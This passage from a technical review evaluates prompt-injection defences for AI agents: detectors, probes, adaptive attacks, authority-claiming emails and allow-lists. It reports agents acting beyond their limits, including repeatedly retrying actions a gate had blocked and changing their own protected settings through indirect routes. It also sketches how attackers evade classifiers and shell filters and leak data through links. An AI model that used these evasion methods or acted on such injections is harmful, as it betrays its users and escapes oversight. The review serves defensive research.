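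These results depend partly on what counts as an injection. More than 90% of the hidden text contained no instructions. Applicants had added lists of skills or invented experience in tiny or background-coloured type, which looks like ordinary résumé content when read as plain text. A classifier trained to find instructions is unlikely to catch it. Zhang and colleagues had more success by looking for concealment. Their faster method checks the size, colour and visibility of text on the page, then uses a language model to assess anything suspicious. They estimate that 86% of its flags are correct, and it takes 1.35 seconds per résumé. The method is suited to the many injections that are hidden from human readers, but it would miss a false account number in an ordinary, visible email.

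False alarms also concentrate on certain topics. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors on single prompts, including harmless ones about security. They measured overall performance with F1, a score up to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. One detector scored above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. For the three detectors they trained themselves, no threshold gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of those prompts. Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke errors, so the rates don't apply to normal traffic. They do suggest that a detector would raise more false alarms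 on an IT department's email than on a travel agent's.

### What activation probes learn

On the standard test, seven simple statistics do nearly as well as activation probes. Kale and Vishwanath traced the reason to the training data in an October 2026 study of six open models, with about 23,000 AgentDojo runs per model. In the usual training data, the injected examples come from just after the agent has read an attack, and the harmless examples come from the same conversations, either before the attack or some time after it. The two groups therefore differ in their position in the conversation as well as in whether there is an injection, so a probe can score highly by learning when injections tend to arrive.

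Four of the seven statistics describe that position, for example by counting the tool outputs the agent has read so far. On their own, they ranked injected moments above harmless ones 80% to 86% of the time. The other three measure text length, which helps because an injection makes an output longer.

Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attacked moment with the same moment in a clean run of the same task, so that position could not reveal which one was attacked. The seven statistics ranked the attacked moment higher only 65% to 75% of the time. The conventional probes fell from a median of 99% to 87%. They do detect the injection itself to some extent, but much less than the standard score suggests.

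The conventional probes also reacted to formatting. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices inside the formatted block that the attacks use, the probes flagged a median of 98% of them at the default threshold. The probes also flagged 90% of harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, and such requests are common in email.

Training on matched clean moments and look-alikes, together with a different fitting method, cut these figures to 11% and 33%. Both kinds of example were necessary, since clean moments alone did little to fix the formatting problem and look-alikes alone left many clean moments flagged. The fix worked less well in applications absent from the training data, where the new probes flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the conventional probes.

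The shortcut does less damage when the threshold is strict. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, the conventional probes caught a median of 79% of successful attacks in those applications, and the new probes caught 95%. Most of that gain came from the fitting method, which reached 91% with the old training data. In new applications, with the threshold set on their own traffic, the conventional probes caught 87% and the new probes 74%. The finding therefore casts more doubt on the benchmark scores than on the use of probes. The figures for the training applications may still be somewhat high, because AgentDojo reuses one attacker account in each application and a probe could learn to recognise it.

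### Screening inside a working agent

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success and task completion on a harder test suite than AgentDojo. The suite's 60 tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each includes a legitimate third-party instruction that the agent has to follow, such as a checkout page's request to log in first, so a filter that treats every instruction in retrieved text as an attack will break the task.

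Dhouib and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2 on both suites with the same filter setup. When the classifier flags an output, the software replaces all of it with a short notice. The table combines results from the two papers and repeats the earlier Gemma result on AgentDojo for comparison.

| Agent's model | Test suite | Attack success, without → with filter | Attacked tasks completed, without → with filter |
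|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | AgentDojo | 39.5% → 16.1% | 64.0% → 42.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | AgentDojo | 11.7% → 5.7% | 39.9% → 35.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | AgentDojo | 5.8% → 2.7% | 80.0% → 58.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | AgentDyn | 53.4% → 37.9% | 55.5% → 34.1% |
| GPT-4o | AgentDyn | 37.8% → 27.2% | 55.5% → 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | AgentDyn | 11.9% → 8.2% | 55.4% → 27.7% |

The filter stopped between half and three fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on AgentDojo, and a little under a third in the cases shown for AgentDyn. Without an attack, it barely reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, consistent with Prompt Guard 2's low false-alarm rate. Under attack, the agents completed far fewer tasks because the filter discarded outputs that also contained information they needed.

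The filter is a poor choice for a model that already resists most injections. With Qwen, it prevented successful attacks in 3.1% of attacked cases but reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.4 percentage points. Spotlighting, which only marks retrieved text, did better on both measures for Qwen, with 0.9% attack success and 85.4% of tasks completed. But with Gemma on AgentDojo, attack success rose slightly under spotlighting, from 39.5% to 43.9%.

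Whether a filter works can depend on how the attack is worded. InjecAgent has a basic version of each attack and an enhanced version, which adds a stock phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The phrase makes attacks more effective against the agent but also easier for the classifier to detect. For the Nemotron agent, Prompt Guard 2 cut the success rate of enhanced attacks from 33.7% to 0.2%, but that of basic attacks only from 26.7% to 24.7%.

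Classifiers with high false-alarm rates did much worse on AgentDyn. Li and colleagues found that ProtectAI's detector reduced attack success to below 1% for all four models they examined most closely. But with the detector, GPT-4o completed none of its tasks even when there was no attack, compared with 53% without it. With PIGuard, it completed 10%. This is unsurprising, because at a false-alarm rate of 30%, a task with seven outputs has about a 92% chance of at least one false alarm, even before counting the legitimate instructions that AgentDyn adds.

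A filter can block most injections with little loss of harmless work. *CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, gives results for several guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 of 64 to 4, but harmless tasks completed fell from 23 of 32 to 13. Another cut successful attacks to 2, and the agent still completed 22 harmless tasks. A fixed set of text patterns blocked every attack, but the agent then finished only 18 of 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard. The sample is small, and patterns that block these two known attacks may do little against others.

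Li and colleagues used older models for their main comparison because developers have probably trained newer ones to resist AgentDojo's standard attack template. The attack success rates they report therefore overstate how dangerous that template is to current agents. The task losses are more likely to persist, because they come from the classifier and from how the software handles a flagged output.

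## How classifiers fare when attackers adapt

The results so far come from static attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues ran the best-known test of adaptive attacks, on twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to make a model break its own rules). Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

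### The 2025 test

Six of the twelve defences screen for injections: four text classifiers, plus MELON and DataSentinel. How hard such a test is for a defence depends on what the attacker can see. Against the text classifiers, the automated attacker saw the classifier's score after each attempt as well as whether it was flagged, so even a failed attempt could show that a revision had brought it closer to evading detection. A stranger who emails someone's assistant learns much less, but anyone who downloads an open detector can see its scores.

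The budget was also large, at up to 800 queries per scenario, though most searches used far fewer and stopped improving after 100 to 200. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, regardless of the effort required. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in 24 hours doesn't offer true security.

The table covers 80 AgentDojo scenarios from the office, Slack and travel settings. The static attack is one of AgentDojo's own templates. The query count is the median for scenarios where the attack eventually worked. The last column covers all of AgentDojo's user tasks, without attacks.

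| Filter | Static attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Queries to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Harmless tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 22 | 59% |
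| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 46 | 39% |

Prompt Guard cost the agent almost nothing in completed tasks and gave it almost no protection. PIGuard held up best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many harmless tasks. Some of its resistance may simply come from flagging so much, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would survive a threshold with a tolerable false-alarm rate. The agent's own model mattered about as much as the filter. GPT-5 Mini without any filter resisted a quarter of the attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted none. (Protect AI's 81% doesn't mean that it made GPT-5 Mini easier to attack, because its figures leave out some attack goals that the filter made impossible.)

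MELON looks for tool calls that the agent would also make without the user's request. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, attacks succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, because some of the injected texts happened to trigger the malicious call only when the user's request was present. When the attacker knew the design, the success rate rose to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues tested DataSentinel on two text-classification tasks. The attacker had to evade the detector and make the model do the other task. The attack evaded the detector every time, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

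Human attackers did even better than the automated search. More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's tool calls as it worked, but were not told which defence, if any, was running. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people because it sets hundreds of them against a single run of the search. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

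Counting success "at least once" also leaves out how many attempts failed. On the one task used to test MELON in the contest, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. On Prompt Guard's task, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it for five of the six models. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and what they had already learned.

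### Tests of newer detectors and models

These are 2025 systems, and both detectors and agents have changed since. The most informative later test is in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the AI search company Perplexity. The test started from injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites. For each of 1,024 tasks, an automated attacker had up to 64 attempts and used a record of the agent's actions to revise the injection after each failure.

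The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks across seven agents. The revised attacks succeeded on 30.7% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5, and 78.8% to 95.4% against the other five. The seven don't include the strongest models of late 2026. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 only on fixed attacks.

They then repeated the test on one of the weaker agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with their new detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, screening each page. The detector has 800 million parameters, and they trained it on pairs of pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. When it flags a page, the agent sees a notice instead of the page.

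| Measure | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Success within 64 attempts, goals that change files, messages or other data | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Average attempts needed (failures count as 64) | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

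The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but a patient attacker could still get past it. Of the 862 attacks that succeeded, 848 used a page that the detector had passed. The other 14 succeeded even though it blocked the page, including some in which the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task. Users might not notice a successful attack, because in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed data, the agent also finished what the user had asked for.

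Figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, follow a similar pattern. A single injection attempt against an agent that operates a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. The safeguards may include more than a classifier, so the 21.5-point difference can't be attributed to a classifier alone.

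An attacker doesn't need to see a detector's scores. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model using only the defended system's final outputs. They tested it against seven defences, including PIGuard, Prompt Guard and DataSentinel, on 13 sets of question-answering, summarising and similar tasks. No defence both resisted the attacks and left the system useful. Those that preserved performance on harmless inputs were easy to break, and the more resistant ones also blocked harmless text. The protected model had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably have resisted more attacks by itself.

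Some developers now report adaptive tests of their own detectors, but "adaptive" can describe very different attackers. *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a 2026 paper on new detection techniques, describes a small test in which the attacker knew how one detector worked, and detection fell from 19 of 20 attacks to none. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of detectors that use a model's internal signals, the attacker never received detector scores and revised attacks only according to whether the agent obeyed. Such a test finds injections that work on the agent, but it doesn't push the attacker to make them look harmless to the detector.

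*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks that held in its developers' tests. When they paraphrased prompts to get past one component, the overall detection rate rose, perhaps because the changes weakened features that another component relies on. But the paraphrasing targeted only the first component, and the injections in the other test followed standard published patterns. The result is encouraging, but the attacker was much weaker than the one Nasr and colleagues used.

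Automated attackers have also improved since 2025, when people outperformed the automated search. By July 2026, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GPT-Red* that OpenAI's trained attacker, also called GPT-Red, found more successful attacks than human testers had on scenarios from an earlier public contest. It reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, which the team calls its most robust model so far, but says robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red attacks models, not filters, and training it took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of that type. Few criminals could copy that today, but a test from 2025 is no longer a good guide to the best available attacker.

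### What it is worth to slow an attacker down

Defenders of classifiers can accept all of these results and still argue that a filter is useful even if it doesn't stop everyone, since most attackers may never make a second attempt. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks, and describe detectors as a useful but limited part of a broader defence.

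In tests by Chen and colleagues, BrowseSafe-Guard prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded with the original injections, but only about a quarter of those that would have succeeded within eight attempts and a tenth within 64. Screening 1,000 pages with it costs about $0.18, compared with $19 to $181 for the large general-purpose models they tried as detectors. It is a cheap way to remove most of a small risk for an agent that reads thousands of pages written by people with no particular interest in its user. A bigger drawback than the price is that the share of harmless tasks completed fell by 6.6 percentage points.

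Laboratory tests may well make adapting easier for attackers than it is in practice. A real attacker may never find out whether the agent read the email or what it did next. Sending 64 versions to the same person might also attract attention, especially if the system logs every email the classifier flags.

However, Prompt Guard and PIGuard are public, so attackers can test attacks on an exact copy and send only the version that works. A private detector makes this harder, but attacks often carry over from one system to another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model write emails to persuade an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a message without authorisation. The most successful emails, reused unchanged, worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. The experiment included no classifier, so it shows only that persuasion transfers between agents. It is less clear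 whether evasion transfers as well between private detectors.

A classifier's value therefore depends on what an attacker could gain. It is worth using against mass-produced injections on the web. But when an assistant can move a company's money, an average of seven extra attempts is little effort for what the attacker could gain.

### Why classifiers miss injections

**Detectors may read the text differently from the agent.** A detector may cut short a page that the agent reads in full, and a page's format can affect detection even when nothing is missing. Chen and colleagues gave detectors the same pages as HTML, as Markdown (a plainer text format) and as an accessibility tree, the outline of a page that screen readers use. Every version contained the full injection. Detection rates were 14 to 16 points lower in Markdown for three types of attack, but only about 4 points lower for attacks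 that openly tell the model to ignore its instructions. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of injections in its best single format and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three formats counted as a detection.

Attackers can also disguise their instructions. SC Media (2026) reported in August that guardrails which scan input as static text can miss disguised instructions that the agent is able to recover. Developers can reduce these misses by screening exactly the text that the agent will read, in the same format. They can't eliminate them, because the agent is usually better at interpreting text than a small classifier and also has the rest of the conversation.

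**Classifiers learn the surface signs of past attacks.** In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), PIGuard as released caught 24% of a new set of ordinary injections and 47% of injections that stay dormant until some condition is met. After further training on examples of both kinds, it caught about 94% of each. It had missed the attacks because of what it had learned, not because the model was too small to recognise them.

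This helps against last year's injections, but retraining always comes after the attacks. Chen and colleagues sorted the injections they found on real websites by type, position on the page and goal. They counted 614 combinations by September 2026, of which 133 had first appeared that year. Their collection probably understates how much was new, because they used an existing classifier and a list of telltale phrases to find candidates. Adaptive attackers produce new injections faster. BrowseSafe-Guard had been trained on thousands of recent injections, but attackers could often get past it by revising an injection a few times.

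**Some injections look like ordinary business messages.** Many of the texts that beat the filters in the 2025 test resembled the procedural notes found in real inboxes. They were not obviously harmful and did not openly override the user's instructions. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector could not flag such texts, especially out of context, without raising many more false alarms. More training helps less against these texts than against unfamiliar wording, because harmless messages look the same.

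### The 8,400 emails

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this weakness in May 2026. They generated 4,200 pairs of professional emails, with the two emails in each pair differing by only one clause. In one email, the clause asserts authority, for example by citing a company policy or an earlier agreement that lets the assistant act. In the other, it makes a neutral request, such as asking the user to confirm a meeting, and sometimes adds that a reply from the assistant would be fine. Neither email contains the stock phrases of known injections.

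They gave all 8,400 emails to Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, without the user's request, and measured the results with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example, here an authority-asserting email, than to a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC compares rankings, so it doesn't depend on a threshold.

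Prompt Guard scored 0.43, so it ranked the neutral email higher slightly more often than not. Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59, which is unlikely to be pure luck with this many emails. Still, no threshold would make either classifier a workable filter for these messages.

The test is limited because Meta trained both classifiers to find explicit attacks, and these emails contain none. The emails were also not especially dangerous as written. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on fewer than 1% of them when the user had asked only for a summary. Llama-3.3-70B sent unauthorised replies to 54.0% of the emails with the claim of authority and 49.8% without it, so the claim made little difference.

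When an attacker revised the emails, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.67% to 96.7% in 150 scenarios, with up to three series of 15 attempts each. The agent had no reliable record of who had written what, and most of the successful emails led it to treat a stranger's claim of permission as the user's own words.

### Can text alone settle whether an instruction is legitimate?

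Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw a stronger conclusion than the AUROC figures alone support. The two versions of each email differ in wording, so a classifier trained on such pairs could probably learn to separate them, as PIGuard learned to catch the newer injections. But it would only learn to detect claims of authority, many of which are true.

The other half of the experiment, which varied the user's request, provides a better argument for the claim. As with the contract email described earlier, replying is right under one request and wrong under the other, but a classifier that reads only the email must give it the same score both times. If the two situations are equally common, any fixed verdict is wrong half the time, however good the training data, so the claim is correct for emails like this one.

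Text alone is still enough to identify most of the injections that detectors have caught so far. Of the 38,675 injections in the collection by Chen and colleagues, 96% use explicit wording, and few legitimate messages tell an AI system to abandon its task. The share is probably lower across the web as a whole, because explicit injections are easier to find. Attackers can also switch to subtler wording if explicit wording stops working.

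One remedy is to give the detector more information, and there is some evidence that context helps, at least for agents. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents a limited responsibility and then a request that fell outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests when it had no earlier exchanges showing what the responsibility normally covered, and 7.0% when it did. The improvement was smaller for GPT-5.4, from 36.2% to 24.5%.

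Guardrail models with more context still make many mistakes. *SkillHarm* (2026) tested two of them against malicious skill files, which are instructions an agent loads for a particular kind of work. At each step, the guardrail saw the user's task, the skill files and everything the agent had done so far. In two settings, GPT-5.6 Terra missed only 4% and 12% of successful attacks, but it also blocked 42% and 40% of the runs in which no attack succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5 missed more of the attacks, 36% and 44%, but blocked fewer of those runs, 26% and 14%.

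Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also turn their informal argument against fixed policies into a proof, which covers an agent with all the context it can get. They divide what the agent observes in a situation w into two parts, O(w) = (z(w), u(w)), where z is the information it has verified and u is the rest. Suppose O is exactly the same in two situations, one where the supplier really has changed banks and one where an attacker has written the same message. The agent can't tell them apart, so it must act with the same probability p in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

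Which error to prefer depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each error does. If one such message in 100 is false, blocking them all is better only if letting a false one through does more than 99 times as much harm as blocking a genuine one. That could easily be true when the message requests a large transfer, but it probably isn't when the message asks to confirm a meeting.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish that such identical situations always exist. Each check the agent can make, such as verifying a cryptographic signature, moves a fact from u to z and may let the agent distinguish two situations that looked the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that an attacker can invent new contexts without limit, while each check covers only some of them. This is a reasonable worry about an assistant that can do almost anything, but a payment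 assistant needs to verify only a few kinds of fact.

Ordinary code can do some of this checking. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an adaptive attacker on a related problem, keeping secrets in a model's instructions from leaking to its users. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only application code that checked each response before the user received it held up, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This task is easier than a guardrail classifier's, because a developer knows in advance which secrets must not appear in a response.

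## Allow-lists of tools, commands and destinations

Application code kept secrets from leaking by checking each response against a known set of secrets. An allow-list similarly checks an agent's actions against a set of permitted ones. It fails when it permits too much, or when the code doesn't apply it to everything the agent does.

### How the software applies a list

When the model proposes a call, code outside the model checks the part that the list covers, which may be the tool's name, a command or a website's address. If that part isn't on the list, the code refuses the call and sends the model an error message.

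A block-list refuses only the actions on it, so it allows any harmful action its author didn't think of. An allow-list refuses everything its author didn't think of, including legitimate work.

An agent keeps working after a refusal, and it may find a permitted way to finish the task or keep attempting forbidden actions. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a gate that checks tool calls against rules written in code. In two of the attacked runs, the agent kept trying to change data until the conversation exceeded the model's context window. The gate had blocked 82 attempts by then.

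An allow-list check can stop only the actions that pass through it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor called FORGE and uses the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that the monitor intercept every relevant action before it has any outside effect. FORGE intercepts tool calls and requests made through common web libraries. It does not intercept data that the agent's code writes directly to a network connection, and in the AgentDojo tests it did not check the agent's final reply to the user. A developer has to find each unchecked route and either add a check or block it.

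### Why the list belongs outside the model

Writing the allow-list into the model's instructions is easier, but relies on the model to follow it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this approach with a proxy, a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools. The tools used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The protocol has no built-in way to restrict tools by an agent's role.

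Uppala sorted 507 tools into areas such as payments and analytics and gave each agent permission for one area. Each of 200 tasks pushed the agent towards a tool from a different area. The tasks were split evenly among outright requests for the forbidden action, implied requests, claims of authority to override the rules, and harmless requests that led up to the forbidden action. The models saw between 71 and 182 tools at once. They worked with no guidance, with a prompt that named every permitted tool and forbade all others, or behind the proxy, which removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. The table shows the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

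| Model | No guidance | List in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The proxy's zeros follow from its design, because a model can't select a tool it hasn't been offered. It also checks each call again on arrival, in case the model names a tool it was never shown, for example one named in an injection.

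The middle column is more informative because it shows that the same prompt nearly stopped Llama from choosing forbidden tools but barely affected Qwen, which a developer couldn't have predicted. When a request only implied the forbidden action, Qwen chose a forbidden tool in 52% of tasks without the list and 58% with it, a difference of three tasks out of 50. Haiku was most vulnerable to claims of authority, at 96% without the list and 22% with it.

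These rates probably overstate how often an agent would disobey in ordinary use. Uppala required the models to choose a tool every time, so they could not decline. The pressure came from the request itself rather than from text planted in a tool's output. Two of the three models are also small.

A second experiment let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the list in the prompt, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. Haiku may just have a low tendency to call tools, since it completed fewer than 20% of the legitimate requests in the same experiment. Behind the proxy, Llama called a permitted tool in 71% of the impossible requests. The proxy therefore limits the damage from a model's mistakes, but the model may still make pointless calls to permitted tools.

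The proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to produce a filtered list on a single test machine. Uppala estimates that writing out 500 permitted tools in the prompt would use about 25,000 tokens per request. Uppala says the proxy offers no protection if someone steals the key that signs agents' identities, or if an attacker controls a tool server and plants malicious tool descriptions in the registry. The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent that hands work to another agent with broader permissions.

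A prohibition in a prompt may also cover only one way of describing an action. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) tested agents that could change their own settings, including some that the prompt told them not to change. When the prompt named the protected fields, a frontier model obeyed it for all 36 requests that used those names, but changed a protected value in 10 of 36 requests that reached the same settings indirectly. When the prompt described the forbidden effects instead, the model refused all the indirect requests but carried out 19 of the 36 that named the fields. A prompt with both descriptions still failed in 4 of 36 cases. The study compared these prompts with a rule that code applies whenever the agent saves a setting. A search for ways around that rule found only the shell, through which an agent can run commands directly. An agent that can edit the file containing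 its allow-list can also change its own limits, so the file has to be out of the agent's reach.

### Tool names

An allow-list of tools is certain to stop an attack if the attacker's goal requires any tool that isn't on the list. If every required tool is on the list, as with the diverted bill, the list has no effect. Argument checks are meant to handle these cases.

A shorter allow-list stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, included 30 high-impact changes that someone had already approved. A fixed allow-list blocked all 30, while a gate that took approval into account let them all through. A list for a whole deployment has to cover every job the agent might do, which for a general office assistant could mean nearly every tool.

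One way around this is to write a new list for each task. Debenedetti and colleagues included such a "tool filter" in AgentDojo in June 2024. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model picks the tools that the user's request needs, and the agent receives only those. An injection can't affect the choice because it arrives too late. With GPT-4o as the agent, the filter cut attack success to 7.5%. (The paper gives both 47.7% and 57.7% for the undefended agent in different tables.)

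The filter did well largely because many of AgentDojo's user tasks only read information, while the attackers want to send or change something. In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues also expected the filter to fail when an agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, such as when its next steps depend on instructions in an email. It might also fail in a long conversation, where an injection could stay inactive until the user makes a request that gives the agent the tools the attack needs.

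In newer measurements, an allow-list of tool names stops most of AgentDojo's attacks, but the size of its drawbacks varies. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) rescored the original 2024 runs on 76 of the 97 tasks. The FORGE paper reran the filter on all four settings with a different attack template, and Yu and colleagues ran it only on the banking tasks.

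| Measurement | Agent's model | Attack success, without → with filter | Harmless tasks completed | Attacked tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 runs, rescored by Shavit | GPT-4o | 45.7% → 6.5% | 67.1% → 69.7% | 51.0% → 56.1% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | GPT-4o | 25.2% → 4.2% | 79.0% → 72.4% | 56.9% → 63.5% |
| Yu and colleagues, banking only | Gemma-4-26B | 46.5% → 11.8% | 79.2% → 58.3% | 64.9% → 49.7% |

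The GPT-4o agent finished more of its attacked tasks with the filter than without it, presumably because fewer injections distracted it. Classifiers that discard whole outputs had the opposite effect. The banking results look worse on every measure. Seven of the nine attacker goals in banking depend on who receives a payment, so the list often has to include the tool the attacker wants. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop in completed tasks to the filter removing tools the user's task needed. There are only 16 banking tasks, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

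Shavit also built a stricter version, in which GPT-5.2 wrote the list and code compared every call with it. The lists averaged 4.1 tools out of the 11 to 28 available. Attack success fell from 45.7% to 10.2%, but the list blocked at least one call in 16.2% of harmless tasks, mostly because GPT-5.2 had left out a tool that the agent turned out to need. Many of the blocked calls only looked up the user's own data. Exempting such lookups from the check cut the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call to 8.8% without letting through any more of the harmful steps that followed them.

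These figures come from replaying old logs and assuming that a refused call ends the attack. A live agent might find another route to the attacker's goal or the user's, so the replay probably overstates both the protection and the lost work. Shavit tried to check this with a live GPT-5.2 agent, but the agent ignored the injection in all 20 undefended runs, so the test could not measure an allow-list's protection.

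The attack success rates in the table also depend on the attackers' goals in AgentDojo, which were fixed before anyone wrote an allow-list. An attacker who knows that an assistant can always send email will choose a goal that requires only email, and won't need to reword or repeat the attack. For that attacker, the 17% of cases in which the permitted tools were enough to achieve the goal is a better guide than the overall success rate. That share would be larger for an agent with a longer allow-list.

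### Shell commands

Coding agents often have a single tool that runs any command in a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. An allow-list of tool names can't permit reading a file while blocking its deletion, because both go through the same tool. Developers therefore list the commands the agent may run, and the software either refuses any other command or asks the user about it.

An allow-list can stop an agent from directly starting an unlisted program if the checker finds every program that a command would start and requires each to be on the list. But a listed program can still do everything it was built to do, which for some programs includes running others. An agent allowed to run a project's tests, for instance, can run any code in the test files, and it may have just written those files.

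Even the narrow guarantee holds only if the checker interprets the command exactly as the shell will. A shell rewrites a command before running it, so text that looks harmless may become something else. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI bypassed the command filters of ten popular agents. Filters that split a command into its parts did better than those that matched raw text, but they still missed some kinds of bypass. Only the coding agent Continue, which evaluates a command in several stages, blocked every attempt. The survey covered command filters in general, so ten out of eleven isn't a failure rate for allow-lists.

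A developer can avoid the parsing problem by giving the agent separate tools for the few operations it needs instead of a shell. This is practical for an assistant that only has to read logs, but much less so for a coding agent, which people use because it can run almost anything.

### Network destinations

A list of network destinations names the sites and servers that the agent's software may contact. If all traffic must pass through a firewall or proxy that applies the list, no tool, command or script can connect to an unlisted server, so the list covers much of what a command list misses. A check inside the agent's own program is weaker, as FORGE's gap for direct network writes shows.

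A destination allow-list doesn't prevent harm within the agent's own environment, such as deleted files. It also permits every use of an allowed site, including harmful ones. If an agent may upload to a file-sharing service, an attacker can open an account on the same service, and the list will allow uploads to it because both accounts have the same server address. Email has the same problem, because the agent contacts the same mail server for every recipient. The recipient is an argument of the call, which the list doesn't check.

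Reading from the web requires the same caution as writing to it, because the address a tool requests can contain private data, which then reaches whoever runs the site. Shavit sorted the 69 tools in AgentDojo into 44 that only read the user's own data, 24 that write or act on the outside world, and one that fetches web pages. In Shavit's strictest design, exempting the web tool along with the ordinary lookups raised the rate of successful harmful steps from 2.0% to 5.8%.

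For an agent that handles money, a destination may be a bank account. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict allow-list of accounts on AgentDojo's banking tasks with Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Even without the list, neither model completed the attacker's goal in any of 20 cases. The list blocked seven calls directed at the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Because the sample was tiny, blocking that one payment cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models. For a model that already resists a known attack, a strict list may do more harm than good, at least until someone finds an attack that works.

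### Links and images in the agent's answer

An agent can also leak data without making a tool call. If its answer contains an image, the user's browser or chat window usually loads it automatically from the address given, and that request may carry private information to the site's owner. A link can leak data in the same way, but only when a person or a preview feature opens it.

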